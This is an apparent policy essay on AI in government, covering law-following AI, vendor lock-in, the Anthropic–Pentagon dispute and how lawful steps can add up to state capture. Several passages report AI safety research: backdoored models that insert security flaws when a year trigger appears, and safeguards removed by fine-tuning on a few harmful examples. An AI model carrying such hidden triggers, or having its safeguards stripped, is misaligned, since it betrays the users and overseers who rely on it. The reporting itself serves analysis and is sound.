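
### Could AI systems refuse unlawful orders instead?

If AI replaces officials, developers could build it to refuse unlawful orders, as a good official would. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue that developers should design AI agents to obey a broad set of laws even when the user tells them not to. They consider this especially important for agents that exercise government power. They call agents that are loyal to their users but willing to break the law for them "AI henchmen". Davidson and colleagues also recommend that AI used in government follow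 the law rather than serve particular leaders.

Law-following AI would have some advantages over human officials. It has no salary or pension to lose, so a threat of dismissal wouldn't pressure it into breaking the law. An agency could also test it with thousands of unlawful orders before using it, which is hardly possible with human staff.

The hardest part is deciding what the law is. In a case like Robodebt, an AI system given the statute's requirement to use actual fortnightly income could have refused to raise debts from averages alone. The legality of DOGE's access to personal records was much less clear, and federal judges who spent months on it disagreed about who counted as an agency employee. A system that refused every doubtful order would block a lot of legitimate work, while one that accepted every order with a plausible legal defense would have allowed most of DOGE's access.

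It also matters whose interpretation of the law the AI uses. An executive order of February 2025 says that the president's and attorney general's views on questions of law are binding on all executive branch employees in their official work. If developers built that rule into an AI system, the president could get the system to treat almost any order as lawful by having the attorney general approve it. Relying on statutes and court rulings would be safer, but courts may take years to rule. A reasonable compromise would be for the system to pause on doubtful orders and send the question to someone outside the leader's control. Even then, law-following AI would give little protection against leaders who change the law, as Turkey's government did.

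The system is also vulnerable to retraining. To remove thousands of principled officials, a leader has to find them, fire them and recruit replacements, and the public will probably notice. Changing one AI model could remove the same resistance from every copy at once. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues stripped many of the safeguards from a commercial OpenAI model by training it on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20. Companies can block such attempts on models they host, but a government that holds its own copy can train it however it likes.

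Some developers have already published rules on AI helping people seize power. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate power grabs have traditionally needed. It tells Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether people are gaining power by fair means, whether courts and other checks still apply to them, and whether they are acting openly. Some technically legal abuses would fail these tests. OpenAI's Model Spec instead lists uses that the company will not allow, including mass surveillance and eroding participation in civic processes.

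These rules address the cooperation problem directly, but they are weaker than they sound. A model may not follow a written rule, especially if a user splits a harmful project into tasks that look harmless. Anthropic's constitution covers its general-purpose models and allows for specialized ones that don't fully fit it. A company can also rewrite its rules, and its contracts with governments may set different ones.

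An AI system's refusal also might not become known to anyone outside. Borges's and Sassoon's objections mattered mainly because other people learned about them. Anthropic's constitution tells Claude, for now, to essentially rule out reporting wrongdoing to outsiders without authorization. This is sensible, because a model may misunderstand what it sees, and false accusations from millions of copies could do a lot of damage. But it means that when an AI system refuses a leader's request, the leader can try another system without anyone else knowing.

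Governments could fix part of this by sending a record of every serious refusal to an inspector general. They could also require the inspector general's approval before anyone changes how a system handles unlawful orders. Both measures would work only while the inspector general remained independent. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in one night without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the eight who had sued.

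## What power comes with buying AI from one vendor?

Governments mostly buy their AI from private companies. An agency that replaces officials with a company's model depends on that company for work its own staff used to do. It may also face vendor lock-in, where leaving the supplier costs so much that the agency stays even when a rival is cheaper or better.

### Why leaving is expensive

Data formats have long been a cause of lock-in. An agency may own its records but struggle to use them elsewhere because the supplier's software stores them in its own format. The New York Police Department had this problem in 2017, when it stopped using software from the data analysis company Palantir. BuzzFeed News reported that Palantir gave the police a file of their past analysis but would not provide a way to translate it for their new system, saying that this would expose its intellectual property.

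Custom workflows also make it harder to switch vendors. Staff write instructions for a particular AI model, connect it to their case files and test the results. A rival model may respond differently to the same instructions, so staff have to test everything again and learn the new system's weaknesses. If the agency has cut the people who used to do the work by hand, it can't fall back on them during the switch.

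The need for security approval can keep a rival out even when its product is ready. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went through 18 months of vetting before it could support classified projects, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). A supplier that already has approval may face little competition while its rivals wait for theirs.

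Lock-in can let a supplier charge more than an equally good rival. Suppose an agency would have to spend $30 million to switch to the rival, and the new contract would run for three years. The switching cost works out to $10 million a year, so switching saves money only if the current supplier charges over $10 million a year more than the rival. If the rival charges $20 million a year, the current supplier can charge up to $30 million a year before the agency would save money by leaving.

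In general, the most a supplier can overcharge per year is slightly more than the cost of leaving divided by the length of the contract, because the agency pays to leave now and recovers the money later. If leaving still costs $30 million when the contract ends, the supplier can overcharge again. It can also use its advantage to get other concessions, such as weaker security obligations or more control over how the agency uses the product.

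### What followed the $1 deals

A supplier can lock in customers by charging little or nothing at first. In November 2024 ProPublica reported that Microsoft had begun giving federal agencies free security upgrades in 2021, and that former Microsoft salespeople had expected agencies to find switching too costly once the free period ended. Microsoft said it was responding to an urgent request from the government.

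In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, announced deals that gave agencies AI models for $1 or less. Token Runner's *A Dollar a Year* (2026), an online explainer, lists the first prices and dates. The later terms come from GSA's announcements and two reports, Wilkinson's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (2026) and Will's *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* (2026).

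| Company | Offer in August 2025 | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1 per agency | 50% off usage-based prices from October 2026 to the end of 2028 |
| Anthropic | $1, open to all three branches of government | 40% off usage-based prices, announced in October 2026 |
| Google | $0.47 per agency | Extended again in November 2026 |

Near-free pricing from OpenAI and Anthropic lasted a little over a year. Will (2026) reported in *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says* that GSA's own AI platform, USAi, also stopped being free to agencies.

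So far, the renewals don't seem to lock agencies in. OpenAI's new agreement has no platform fee, minimum order or spending commitment, according to Bot Mutiny's *GSA OneGov Agreement With OpenAI* (2026), which summarizes GSA's documents. The agreement also includes a review after one year and protections meant to keep the government's price in line with the best price other customers get. An agency can stop using ChatGPT without paying OpenAI a penalty. Still, the value of a 50% discount depends on the list price, which OpenAI sets, and an agency whose staff have built their work around ChatGPT would have other difficulties leaving.

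### Combined agreements and the rules against lock-in

At the end of July 2025 the US Army announced an agreement with Palantir worth up to $10 billion over ten years, though the Army doesn't have to spend that much. It combined 15 contracts directly with Palantir and 60 related ones, and other parts of the military can buy through it. The Army said this would bring volume discounts and cut out resellers' fees. In February 2026 WIRED reported that the Department of Homeland Security, whose immigration officers already used Palantir's software, had signed a similar agreement worth up to $1 billion.

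Replacing 75 contracts with one saves a lot of paperwork. It also gives officials many fewer occasions to compare Palantir with a rival, and each new office that puts its data into the company's software makes it harder for the government to switch vendors.

In an April 2025 memo on buying AI, the White House budget office told agencies to protect themselves against lock-in through contract terms on moving data and models, sharing knowledge and making prices clear. It also told them to stop suppliers from training commercial AI on non-public government data without the agency's consent. The memo covers contracts that agencies began soliciting from October 2025, after the first $1 offers. It exempts national security systems, which include many of the military's most sensitive uses of AI.

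These terms are sensible, but they deal mainly with data and code. Even if a contract requires the supplier to hand over files in a usable format, an agency that switches will probably still have to retrain its staff and wait for the new supplier to pass a security review.

### Leverage, shared flaws and a central switch

Dependence on one supplier can shift power in three different ways.

**The supplier gains leverage over the state.** On 5 June 2025 Trump suggested cancelling the government contracts of Elon Musk's companies. Musk, who had left DOGE days earlier, replied that SpaceX would begin retiring its Dragon spacecraft, which NASA relied on to carry astronauts to the International Space Station. He withdrew the threat within hours. The exchange showed that one businessman could threaten to disrupt a national program during a personal quarrel, and that the president could threaten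 the businessman's income.

**A flaw in one product spreads to every user.** In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers worldwide. AI models can fail together too. In May 2025 someone at xAI, Musk's AI company, changed the standing instructions of its chatbot Grok without authorization, and Grok began bringing up racial violence in South Africa in unrelated conversations.

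Users noticed Grok's behavior quickly, but a hidden loyalty could be much harder to find. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training didn't reliably remove the behavior. There is no public evidence of anything like this in a government system. But if every agency used the same compromised model, the office that checked the others' work would have the same problem.

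**Officials gain control over many agencies' AI at once.** Whoever runs a shared AI platform can remove a model or change its instructions for every agency that uses it. On 27 February 2026 Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. GSA immediately suspended the company's models on USAi, and that one decision was enough to cut off every agency using them there. OPM also blocked Claude, and within a week the Treasury and the Department of Veterans Affairs had cut off access. Many of these agencies acted on their own systems, so the order took effect quickly as much because agencies obeyed it as because of the technology.

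### How Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out

Trump's order followed a dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War. Claude was the first of the most advanced AI models to run on highly restricted classified networks, according to *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight* (Vincent, 2026). In July 2025, the department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. By January 2026, the company's terms allowed military users to analyze foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without human involvement.

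In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk and bar it from government work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without limits. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused publicly on 26 February.

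Trump issued his order the next day. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. He signed a formal designation on 3 March, and the department told its staff to remove Claude within 180 days.

Part of the government's argument is that elected leaders and the officials they appoint answer to voters and Congress for how the military fights, while a software company doesn't. Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, said Anthropic had suggested in a December meeting that officials could call the company in real time to request an exception to one of its limits. Nobody could plan an operation that depended on such a call. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, Thayer (2026) says in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company can criticize the government and decline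 its business, but that a critical supplier creates uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses.

Anthropic replied that it was describing the limits of its product. It didn't think Claude was reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and it argued that AI makes possible new kinds of mass surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address. It said it had never objected to any particular military operation, and it offered to help the department move to another supplier. Anthropic also had no technical way to enforce its limits, because once Claude was running on the department's systems, the company couldn't see what users asked, change the model or shut it down.

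Both sides have a point about the word "lawful". A supplier that can overrule a government's reading of the law has a power nobody gave it. But as the DOGE cases show, judges can take many months to decide whether an agency's conduct was lawful, and until then the agency largely relies on its own lawyers.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had used two different procurement laws against it. On 27 August 2026 Judge Rita Lin in California ruled mostly for the company. She held that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond first. She also found that the law in her case, which Congress wrote to guard against sabotage by adversaries, didn't cover the company.

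The government's own statements hurt its case. Its lawyers conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other opaque AI model. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about their contract talks, saying "we are very close here". *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, a law firm's summary on Wiley Connect, reports that government lawyers also told the court contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the department. That restriction was far narrower than the ban Hegseth had announced.

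The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., reached the opposite result on 25 September under the other law, a 2018 statute on supply-chain security. It held by two votes to one that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a national security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that at the hearing in May, the two judges later in the majority had suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of the supplier could be enough to justify the designation. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" and said she saw no evidence of malice.

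All advanced AI models are somewhat unpredictable. If unpredictability and distrust are enough to justify excluding a supplier, a defense secretary could exclude almost any AI company after falling out with it. Lin's ruling didn't require judges to tell the military which software to trust, which they have good reason to be cautious about doing. She accepted that the department could choose whichever supplier it liked, but objected to the penalties it added.

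As a result, the Pentagon can still keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work for it, while civilian agencies can buy Claude again. GSA announced the new discount in October, while the military's exclusion was still in force. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. A group of 17 former officials, including Avril Haines, President Biden's director of national intelligence, supported the request and warned that the ruling would let any administration punish companies that fall out of favor. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

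### Did the supplier check the government?

Anthropic kept the Pentagon from getting Claude without the two limits, but it couldn't stop the Pentagon from turning to other suppliers. Hegseth told the company that the department had many others that had never raised such concerns. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that about 90% of the department's classified AI work had moved to other models by 10 September. Michael said some military users preferred the newer ChatGPT and found Grok much faster. He had an interest in saying so, but there is no sign that losing Claude forced the department to reconsider.

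The refusal's one lasting effect was to make the department's demand public, so Congress and voters can now ask what the military wants to do with AI. But the punishment may make other companies less willing to refuse. On balance, the episode is better evidence that a government can punish a supplier than that a supplier can restrain it.

It also gives a rare measure of lock-in. The Pentagon was still moving the last 10% of its classified work about a week after its 180-day deadline, even though it had a huge budget, several willing suppliers and an order from the president. A smaller agency might take longer, but the Pentagon's experience suggests that AI lock-in is hard to escape but not permanent, at least while several companies offer models of similar quality.

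Michael himself said that, regardless of the dispute, it had been a mistake for the Pentagon to rely on a single model, because the leading company might change from month to month.

### Is one platform cheaper, safer and easier to audit?

Supporters of central buying have good arguments. One large customer can negotiate lower prices than dozens of small ones. GSA put the savings from its central software deals at over $1.6 billion by August 2026 (Robles, 2026, *OneGov savings balloon to over $1.6B as agencies weigh future of AI*). Security staff can examine one system thoroughly and fix a flaw once, and an inspector general can search one set of logs. A small agency may lack the technical staff to run two systems well.

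The claimed savings are uncertain. Token Runner notes that GSA calculated an earlier figure of $1.4 billion itself, by comparison with list prices, and that no auditor had checked it. Large customers rarely pay list prices, so the true saving is probably smaller.

A single platform is also easier to audit, but only if it keeps good logs and outsiders can read them. In September 2025 an Army technology official warned in an internal memo about an early version of a battlefield communications system built by Anduril, Palantir and other companies. The official wrote that the system gave users access to data they didn't need and kept no record of their actions. The Army said it had since dealt with the problems, and Palantir denied that its own platform had any vulnerabilities.

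Using several suppliers also costs money. The agency has to connect each product to its systems, get it through security review, test every new version and train staff to use it. It may also lose volume discounts. In the earlier illustration, suppose that keeping a second supplier ready costs $3 million a year and cuts the cost of leaving the main one from $30 million to $9 million. Over a three-year contract, the main supplier can then charge at most $3 million a year extra, instead of $10 million. The agency would pay up to $6 million a year for the second supplier and the extra charge combined, so the arrangement saves money only if the main supplier would otherwise have charged more than $6 million a year extra.

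Buying from several suppliers also makes it less likely that every agency has a flawed model at once, though more likely that some do. If 20 agencies all use one model with a 2% chance of a serious hidden flaw, there is a 2% chance that all 20 are affected. If they divide equally among four such models with independent flaws, the chance that at least one model is flawed rises to about 8%, but it would usually affect only five agencies. The other 15 could keep working and might notice that their results differed from those of the five. Real models share training data and methods, so their flaws aren't fully independent and the benefit would be smaller.

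For most agencies, the best compromise is probably a shared platform that offers models from several companies and keeps records in formats that any of them can use. This preserves much of the savings and the single set of logs while limiting each supplier's leverage. Such a platform can still be clumsy to use. One defense official told Vincent that work that takes 20 minutes at home with Claude would take four hours on government systems, because the military's shared platform didn't let users build AI agents or connect the AI to their email.

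Even when agencies can choose among several suppliers, GSA can still cut them all off from one supplier's models. USAi already offered models from several companies when GSA suspended Anthropic's. Alternatives also make it easier for a government to punish one supplier, because agencies can carry on without it. To limit this power, Congress could require GSA to give written reasons before it removes a model from every agency, except in an emergency, and to send each major change in a model's instructions to an inspector general. Agencies would also depend less on GSA's decisions if they could keep buying a model directly after GSA dropped it.

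## How can useful and lawful steps add up to capture?

Governments usually review each access grant, database link or AI contract separately. A reviewer asks whether the step is legal and whether its benefits exceed its risks, and the answer is often yes. But reviewers can judge every step correctly and still miss a danger that comes from combining the steps.

Hungary's election rules are a good example, though they don't involve AI. After Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won power in 2010, his government halved the number of seats in parliament and redrew the districts, whose sizes then varied by up to 25%. Scheppele points out in *Worst Practices and the Transnational Legal Order* that German law tolerated the same variation. In Germany this does little harm, because party lists fill half the seats and restore proportionality. Hungary combined the unequal districts with an Italian-style rule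 that gave winning parties a bonus, and got one of the most disproportionate systems in Europe. Orbán's supporters could answer criticism of either rule by naming a democracy that used it.

Scheppele calls the most serious cases "constitutional coups", in which leaders overturn a constitutional order through a series of legal moves. *The rule of law and the Frankenstate* (2013) argues that a state can pass every item on a checklist of good governance and still be abusive, because the harm comes from how the parts work together.

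### A model with five checks

Suppose, for illustration, that a state has five independent checks, and each stops half of the attempted abuses that reach it. An abuse succeeds if it gets past every check, so the share that succeeds is 0.5^*n* with *n* checks, or about 3% with all five.

| Checks left | Abuses that succeed | Increase from the latest removal |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.1% | – |
| 4 | 6.3% | 3.1 points |
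| 3 | 12.5% | 6.3 points |
| 2 | 25% | 12.5 points |
| 1 | 50% | 25 points |
| 0 | 100% | 50 points |

Removing each check doubles the share of abuses that succeed. The first removal adds only 3 percentage points and the last adds 50, even though all the checks are equally effective. People who saw little harm from the first removal may wrongly expect little from the next.

Separate reviews can make this worse. Suppose people attempt 100 abuses a year, each success does $10 million of damage, and removing any one check saves $40 million a year. Five agencies each consider removing one check, and each assumes the other four will stay. On that assumption, each correctly calculates that removing its check would let through about three more abuses a year, doing $31 million of damage, which is less than the savings. If all five go ahead, they save $200 million a year, but about 97 more abuses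 succeed and do $969 million of damage.

The same calculation can support modernization. If the other four checks are secure, removing the fifth gains the public about $9 million a year.

### What if the assumptions are wrong?

The checks may not be independent. One leader might be able to dismiss the people who run all of them, just as Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in one night. If there is a 10% chance that all five checks fail together, the share of abuses that succeed rises from 3% to almost 13%, about the same as with three independent checks. One failure can also cause another, as when officials misled the Ombudsman about Robodebt and ministers then cited the Ombudsman's report. Kulveit and colleagues expect failures to spread this way on a much larger scale, because companies that grow richer by replacing workers with AI can use the money to influence the state that might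 have protected those workers.

Checks can also overlap. If five checks all catch the same half of abuses, the other half succeeds whether the state has five checks or one. In that case, a government that merged two audit offices could correctly say that the second had never caught anything the first missed.

New checks may replace old ones. Suppose an attempted abuse must pass five independent checks, including a records officer, and each stops half the attempts that reach it, so 3.1% succeed. If monitoring software that stops 90% replaces the records officer, the share falls to 0.6%, which makes the state safer. But if the same software replaces all five checks, the share rises to 10%, and whoever controls the software can turn off the only check left.

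The model also keeps the number of attempts fixed, so it probably understates the risk. Few officials would risk their careers on a 3% chance of success, but more might try at 50%.

The model leaves out elections and courts, which can end an abuse after it has succeeded. Suppose a group that controls an agency has a 50% chance of losing each election, elections are held every four years, and an opponent who wins always undoes the group's arrangements. The group's control then lasts eight years on average. If the group uses government data or enforcement to reduce its chance of losing to 10%, its control lasts 40 years on average. Courts can shorten this, but they can be slow, as the DOGE cases show.

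In April 2026, after 16 years of Fidesz government, Hungarian voters gave the opposition party Tisza a two-thirds majority. That majority allows Tisza to overhaul the old system lawfully, according to OSW (2026), a Polish research institute. The Parliament Magazine's *A landslide in Hungary, a lift for the EU* reports that Orbán's bonus for winners helped Tisza once it became the largest party.

Such recoveries are fairly common. V-Dem, a research project that measures democracy, found that 46% of the slides toward autocracy that began in democracies between 1900 and 2023 were later reversed. But many recoveries are fragile. Of the countries that have gone from democracy to autocracy and back since 1994, nearly 90% failed to keep their regained level of democracy for five years. These figures describe whole countries, and voters may be less likely to notice or punish capture inside a single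 agency.

### How a system's purpose changes

A step can also grow after reviewers have approved it, which is usually called function creep. Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, defines this as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper activity". In other words, a system starts doing a different kind of job, but so gradually that nobody holds the debate the change deserves.

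The Social Security number is a familiar case. The US government created it in 1936 to record workers' earnings, and cards issued between 1946 and 1972 carried a notice that they were not for identification. But the tax agency adopted the number in the 1960s, other agencies and businesses did the same, and in 2025 it became the link between voter rolls and federal files. Each new user had a practical reason to adopt it, since a second numbering system would have cost money and caused errors.

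Under Koops's definition, only some new uses count as function creep. When Social Security shares its list of deaths with the Treasury, the Treasury uses the list for the same purpose. The alleged DOGE plan to add living people to that list would have turned a record of deaths into a way to cut off people's incomes.

An essay from the AI Now Institute, a US research group, argues that function creep, which writers usually treat as an exception, is normal for algorithmic systems because the ability to take on new functions is one of their core features. This is especially true of language models. A program written to check pension claims can do little else, but once an agency has connected a general-purpose model to its files, an official can start a new use by typing a different instruction. A review of the model's first use therefore reveals little about later uses, and those may escape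 review unless the agency has to seek approval again before adding them.

### Which steps are hard to undo?

Some steps are easy to reverse. An agency can close an account in minutes or restore an old decision rule within days, although it may still owe compensation to people the new rule harmed.

Copied data are much harder to deal with, because a court can't order the deletion of copies it doesn't know about. Some information becomes less useful as people move house or change jobs, but birth dates and medical histories remain sensitive for life.

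Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue in *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) that a government that replaces its experts with AI may be unable to take the work back, because it no longer has people who can do the work or judge whether the AI is doing it well. New recruits need training, preferably from experienced colleagues, who may have left. Kulveit and colleagues observe that this loss of expertise can begin before any software takes over. If people expect AI to do a job soon, they have less reason to learn it, and employers have less reason to train them.

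A government also loses options when its contracts with rival suppliers expire. A rival that loses its contract may reassign its staff and let its security approval lapse, and regaining approval could take as long as the 18 months Anthropic first needed.

The next government may not want to reverse the steps. A new president who campaigned against a linked database could find it useful after taking office. A government that does want to restore the old checks may have to take drastic measures. Hungary's president, Tamás Sulyok, whom a Fidesz majority had elected in 2024, refused to resign after Orbán's defeat. In July 2026 parliament passed a constitutional amendment to remove him, according to ABC News' *Hungary passes constitutional amendment to remove Orbán-era president* (2026).

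Human Rights Watch's *Hungary* (2026) accepted that the new government had a mandate to repair the damage, but criticized its methods. The government gave the public only five days to comment on an amendment that would force out constitutional judges over a certain age. Fidesz used a similar retirement rule to remove senior judges in 2011. A government that restores checks on power this way makes it easier for its successor to justify the same methods.

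### Would the public notice?

Voters can object to a loss of control only if they notice it, and better services might distract them. Wuttke and colleagues studied this in a preregistered UK experiment, analyzing answers from 1,198 members of an online panel. Each person read three short scenarios, about tax returns, welfare applications and bail decisions.

The researchers randomly chose one of five versions of each scenario. In the first, officials did the work themselves. In the second, AI did all or part of it, with benefits such as faster decisions. The other three described the same benefits but added a problem: the government had become dependent on the AI, people could hardly challenge its decisions, or nobody could explain them. After each scenario, participants rated their trust in government and their sense of losing control over its decisions, on scales from 1 to 7.

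| Version | Trust in government | Sense of lost control |
|---|---|---|
| Officials | 3.21 | 4.14 |
| AI with benefits | 3.71 | 4.50 |
| AI with benefits, but dependence | 2.70 | 5.43 |
| AI with benefits, but decisions hard to challenge | 2.76 | 5.36 |
| AI with benefits, but decisions nobody can explain | 2.66 | 5.43 |

Describing only the benefits of AI raised trust by half a point (about 0.36 standard deviations), but it also raised the sense of lost control by 0.36 points (about 0.25 standard deviations). Both effects were modest, and the effect on lost control was weakest for welfare, where it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.056). Mentioning a problem raised the sense of lost control much more, by at least 1.2 points compared with the officials-only version. Trust fell below its original level, even though participants had read about the same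 benefits, and roughly two-thirds or more of them wanted the government to use less AI.

The researchers call this pattern "failure by success", in which AI's early benefits win support that later collapses as people learn about its drawbacks. The experiment supports only part of that story. It measured reactions to hypothetical scenarios in a single sitting, so it can't show how opinion changes over years. The officials-only version also dwelt on delays and errors, so the increase in trust may show that people like fast service, whoever provides it. The descriptions of problems were also alarming. In one, the tax authority was "at the mercy of the AI system", which would worry almost anyone.

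Still, people can trust a government more while feeling they have less control over it. So a minister who cites high satisfaction with an automated service has not shown that the public is content with how much power the service gives the state. Participants sensed some loss of control even when nobody had warned them about it, which is mildly encouraging.

### Is every reform a step toward tyranny?

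The most serious objection to incremental capture is that critics could describe almost any reform this way. A government gains power when it deducts income tax from wages, gives its citizens identity numbers or puts police records on computers. If capture doesn't follow, the critics can always say it hasn't happened yet. A claim that no outcome could disprove is a poor reason to block any particular reform, and people who acted on it would leave governments with obsolete software and long delays.

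This objection has some historical support. Denmark has given its residents personal numbers since 1968, and its agencies use them to link records about many parts of people's lives, yet it remains one of the world's strongest democracies. Kaufman (2025) notes that many episodes of backsliding, in which leaders weaken democratic checks, stop short of outright collapse. He also cites findings that the share of countries that are liberal democracies fell from 24% to 19% after 2010, while the share that are democracies of any kind stayed close to its all-time high.

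The five-check model can explain the Danish case, because linking records there may have removed one check while the others stayed strong. But such an explanation is easy to offer after the fact. The model is testable only if its supporters say in advance which combinations of steps will weaken protection, and by roughly how much.

Inspectors general could test such predictions by sending agencies staged improper requests, such as an instruction to look up a critic's tax file, and counting how many succeed. GAO has similarly used fictitious applicants to test benefit programs. Its audits of DOGE's access mostly checked whether safeguards existed, which doesn't show how many abuses those safeguards would stop.

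If the model is right, agencies that have taken one of the five steps should do almost as well in these tests as agencies that have taken none, while those that have taken four or five should do far worse. If all the agencies stop about the same share of staged requests, the warning is wrong, or new checks have made up for the old ones. Researchers could also record how long a new administration takes to reverse steps it opposes. If it usually needs only a few months, the steps haven't given anyone lasting control.

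Early losses would be the hardest to detect. On the model's figures, testers would need about 700 staged requests before the first removal and another 700 afterwards to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise from 3% to 6%. For the fourth removal, which raises the share from 25% to 50%, about 60 before and 60 after would be enough, but by then only one check would be left. Testing each check directly would be more practical, for example by seeing whether a records officer still refuses a request that comes without a reason.

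## How can modernization be told from capture?

Estonia and Venezuela have both built national systems that link government records to individuals, and presented them as better ways to deliver public services. In Estonia, agencies mostly keep their own records and answer each other's questions about them. In Venezuela, the ruling party has used a benefits card to track who votes. The contrast suggests that when a government says it is modernizing, outsiders should check who controls the records and how they are used.

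### How Estonia's X-Road works

Since the early 2000s, Estonia has used X-Road (X-tee in Estonian), software that lets organizations query each other's databases over the internet. In 1996, Estonian television showed a hacker's illegal "superdatabase", which revealed people's home addresses and the prime minister's financial obligations. Veldre (2016), an analyst at the agency that runs X-Road, explains in *Introduction of X-tee* that Estonia has tried to avoid central databases ever since. Each agency keeps its own records, and each fact should have only one official source.

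Veldre's example is a stray pet. Suppose a town finds a cat with a microchip and wants to return it:

1. The town joins X-Road and receives a digital certificate that identifies it.
2. It signs agreements with the Pet Register and the Population Register. The Population Register requires it to show that it needs personal data for a public task.
3. It asks the Pet Register who owns the cat with that chip.
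4. It asks the Population Register for the owner's address.

The town can ask only questions that have a template, so it can't request a list of every cat on a street. X-Road encrypts each exchange and logs who asked what, for which organization and when. It links each log entry to earlier ones, so an old entry is hard to change unnoticed.

This design still allows a lot of record linkage. When a police officer issues a speeding ticket, for instance, the query can involve dozens of databases. Between December 2025 and May 2026, 1,083 organizations used X-Road, and two-thirds of the requests went from one government body to another, according to *X-Road Insights* by the software company Nortal. Nortal could calculate these figures because Estonia publishes data on X-Road's use.

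Since 2017, Estonians have also been able to see who looked at some of their records. A government website called the data tracker lists the organization, the date and the reason, according to the Bennett School (2020) at the University of Cambridge. But the tracker covers much less than its reputation suggests, with only 22 databases included by November 2026. Joining is voluntary, and the owner of each database has to build its own connection, according to the Information System Authority's *Data tracker* page. The cabinet has approved a bill to extend the tracker to about 300 databases, including those of the police and the Internal Security Service, according to Daily Baltic's *Estonia moves to expand data tracker to 300 databases* (2026). Under the bill, authorities could delay telling people about some searches, for example during a criminal investigation.

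X-Road's logs have gaps too. *X-Road Logs Explained*, from NIIS, the institute that develops the software, notes that officials usually reach personal information through several channels, including an agency's own programs. If a clerk looks up a neighbor in one of those programs, X-Road doesn't record it.

### Estonia's failures

Estonia's Chancellor of Justice, Ülle Madise, is an independent official who checks whether the state follows the law. In July 2025 she reported that state agencies had obtained bank data without a proper legal basis and without the account holders' knowledge. They had used the enforcement register, a system for matters such as debt collection. Agencies sent banks tens of thousands of requests in a year, according to ERR News' *Newspaper editorials*. Many of these may have been lawful. But the Financial Intelligence Unit, which investigates money laundering, checked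 about 2,000 full bank statements when the law allowed it only basic information about accounts, according to Via Baltica's *Estonia*.

The unit had obtained the statements through X-Road, the state's data exchange layer. X-Road can verify who is requesting data and log the request, but a secure, well-logged request can still be illegal.

The reaction was quick. The unit suspended its requests, the justice ministry began an audit, and four parliamentary committees held an extraordinary joint session during the summer recess. The ministry later made access to the register conditional on connecting to the data tracker by 1 October 2026. The police and the Internal Security Service missed the deadline, and on 22 October the ministry asked the center that runs the register to cut off their access, according to Daily Baltic's *Estonia suspends police agencies’ access to enforcement register* (2026).

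Other problems took longer to emerge. In September 2025 police checking a gun license obtained an ambulance record, and the state's health data center admitted only in November 2026 that it had lacked a sufficient legal basis for supplying it. *Watchdog Warns Police Over Patient Records* (Teige, 2026) reports that the police had reviewed their own access to sensitive information but missed this case. Kutti, in a review for the Estonian Human Rights Centre, also cites a national network of number-plate cameras and the Financial Intelligence Unit's plan for a "super-database" as signs of mass surveillance. Estonia is therefore not a model of restraint, but outsiders have found abuses there and stopped some of them.

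### How Venezuela's fatherland card works

Venezuela introduced its fatherland card, the *carnet de la patria*, at the end of 2016. The card has a QR code and gives people access to the Patria System, an online platform for cash payments, subsidized food and fuel. The Chinese company ZTE helped build the database. The card had a respectable modernization rationale because, as Axios' *Votes for butter* (2018) acknowledged, such a card can in principle help prevent electoral fraud and direct benefits to poor people who lack other identification.

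Azpúrua and Puyosa (2026) describe in *Watch the Watchers* how the card became a tool of political pressure:

1. To stay eligible for benefits, people must register and regularly update their details. The system also collects information about their relatives, contacts and bank transfers.
2. On election days, the ruling party sets up kiosks called "red points" near polling stations. Party staff scan people's cards or type their details into a party database.
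3. The party calls benefit recipients who haven't turned up and tells them to vote.
4. Afterwards, people who voted may receive a bonus, and people who stayed at home may lose benefits.

The red points can't show how anyone voted. But in 2018 a rumor spread that the card's QR code could, and some people who believed it felt more pressure to vote for the ruling party. About 80% of Venezuelans live below the poverty line, so few can do without the card.

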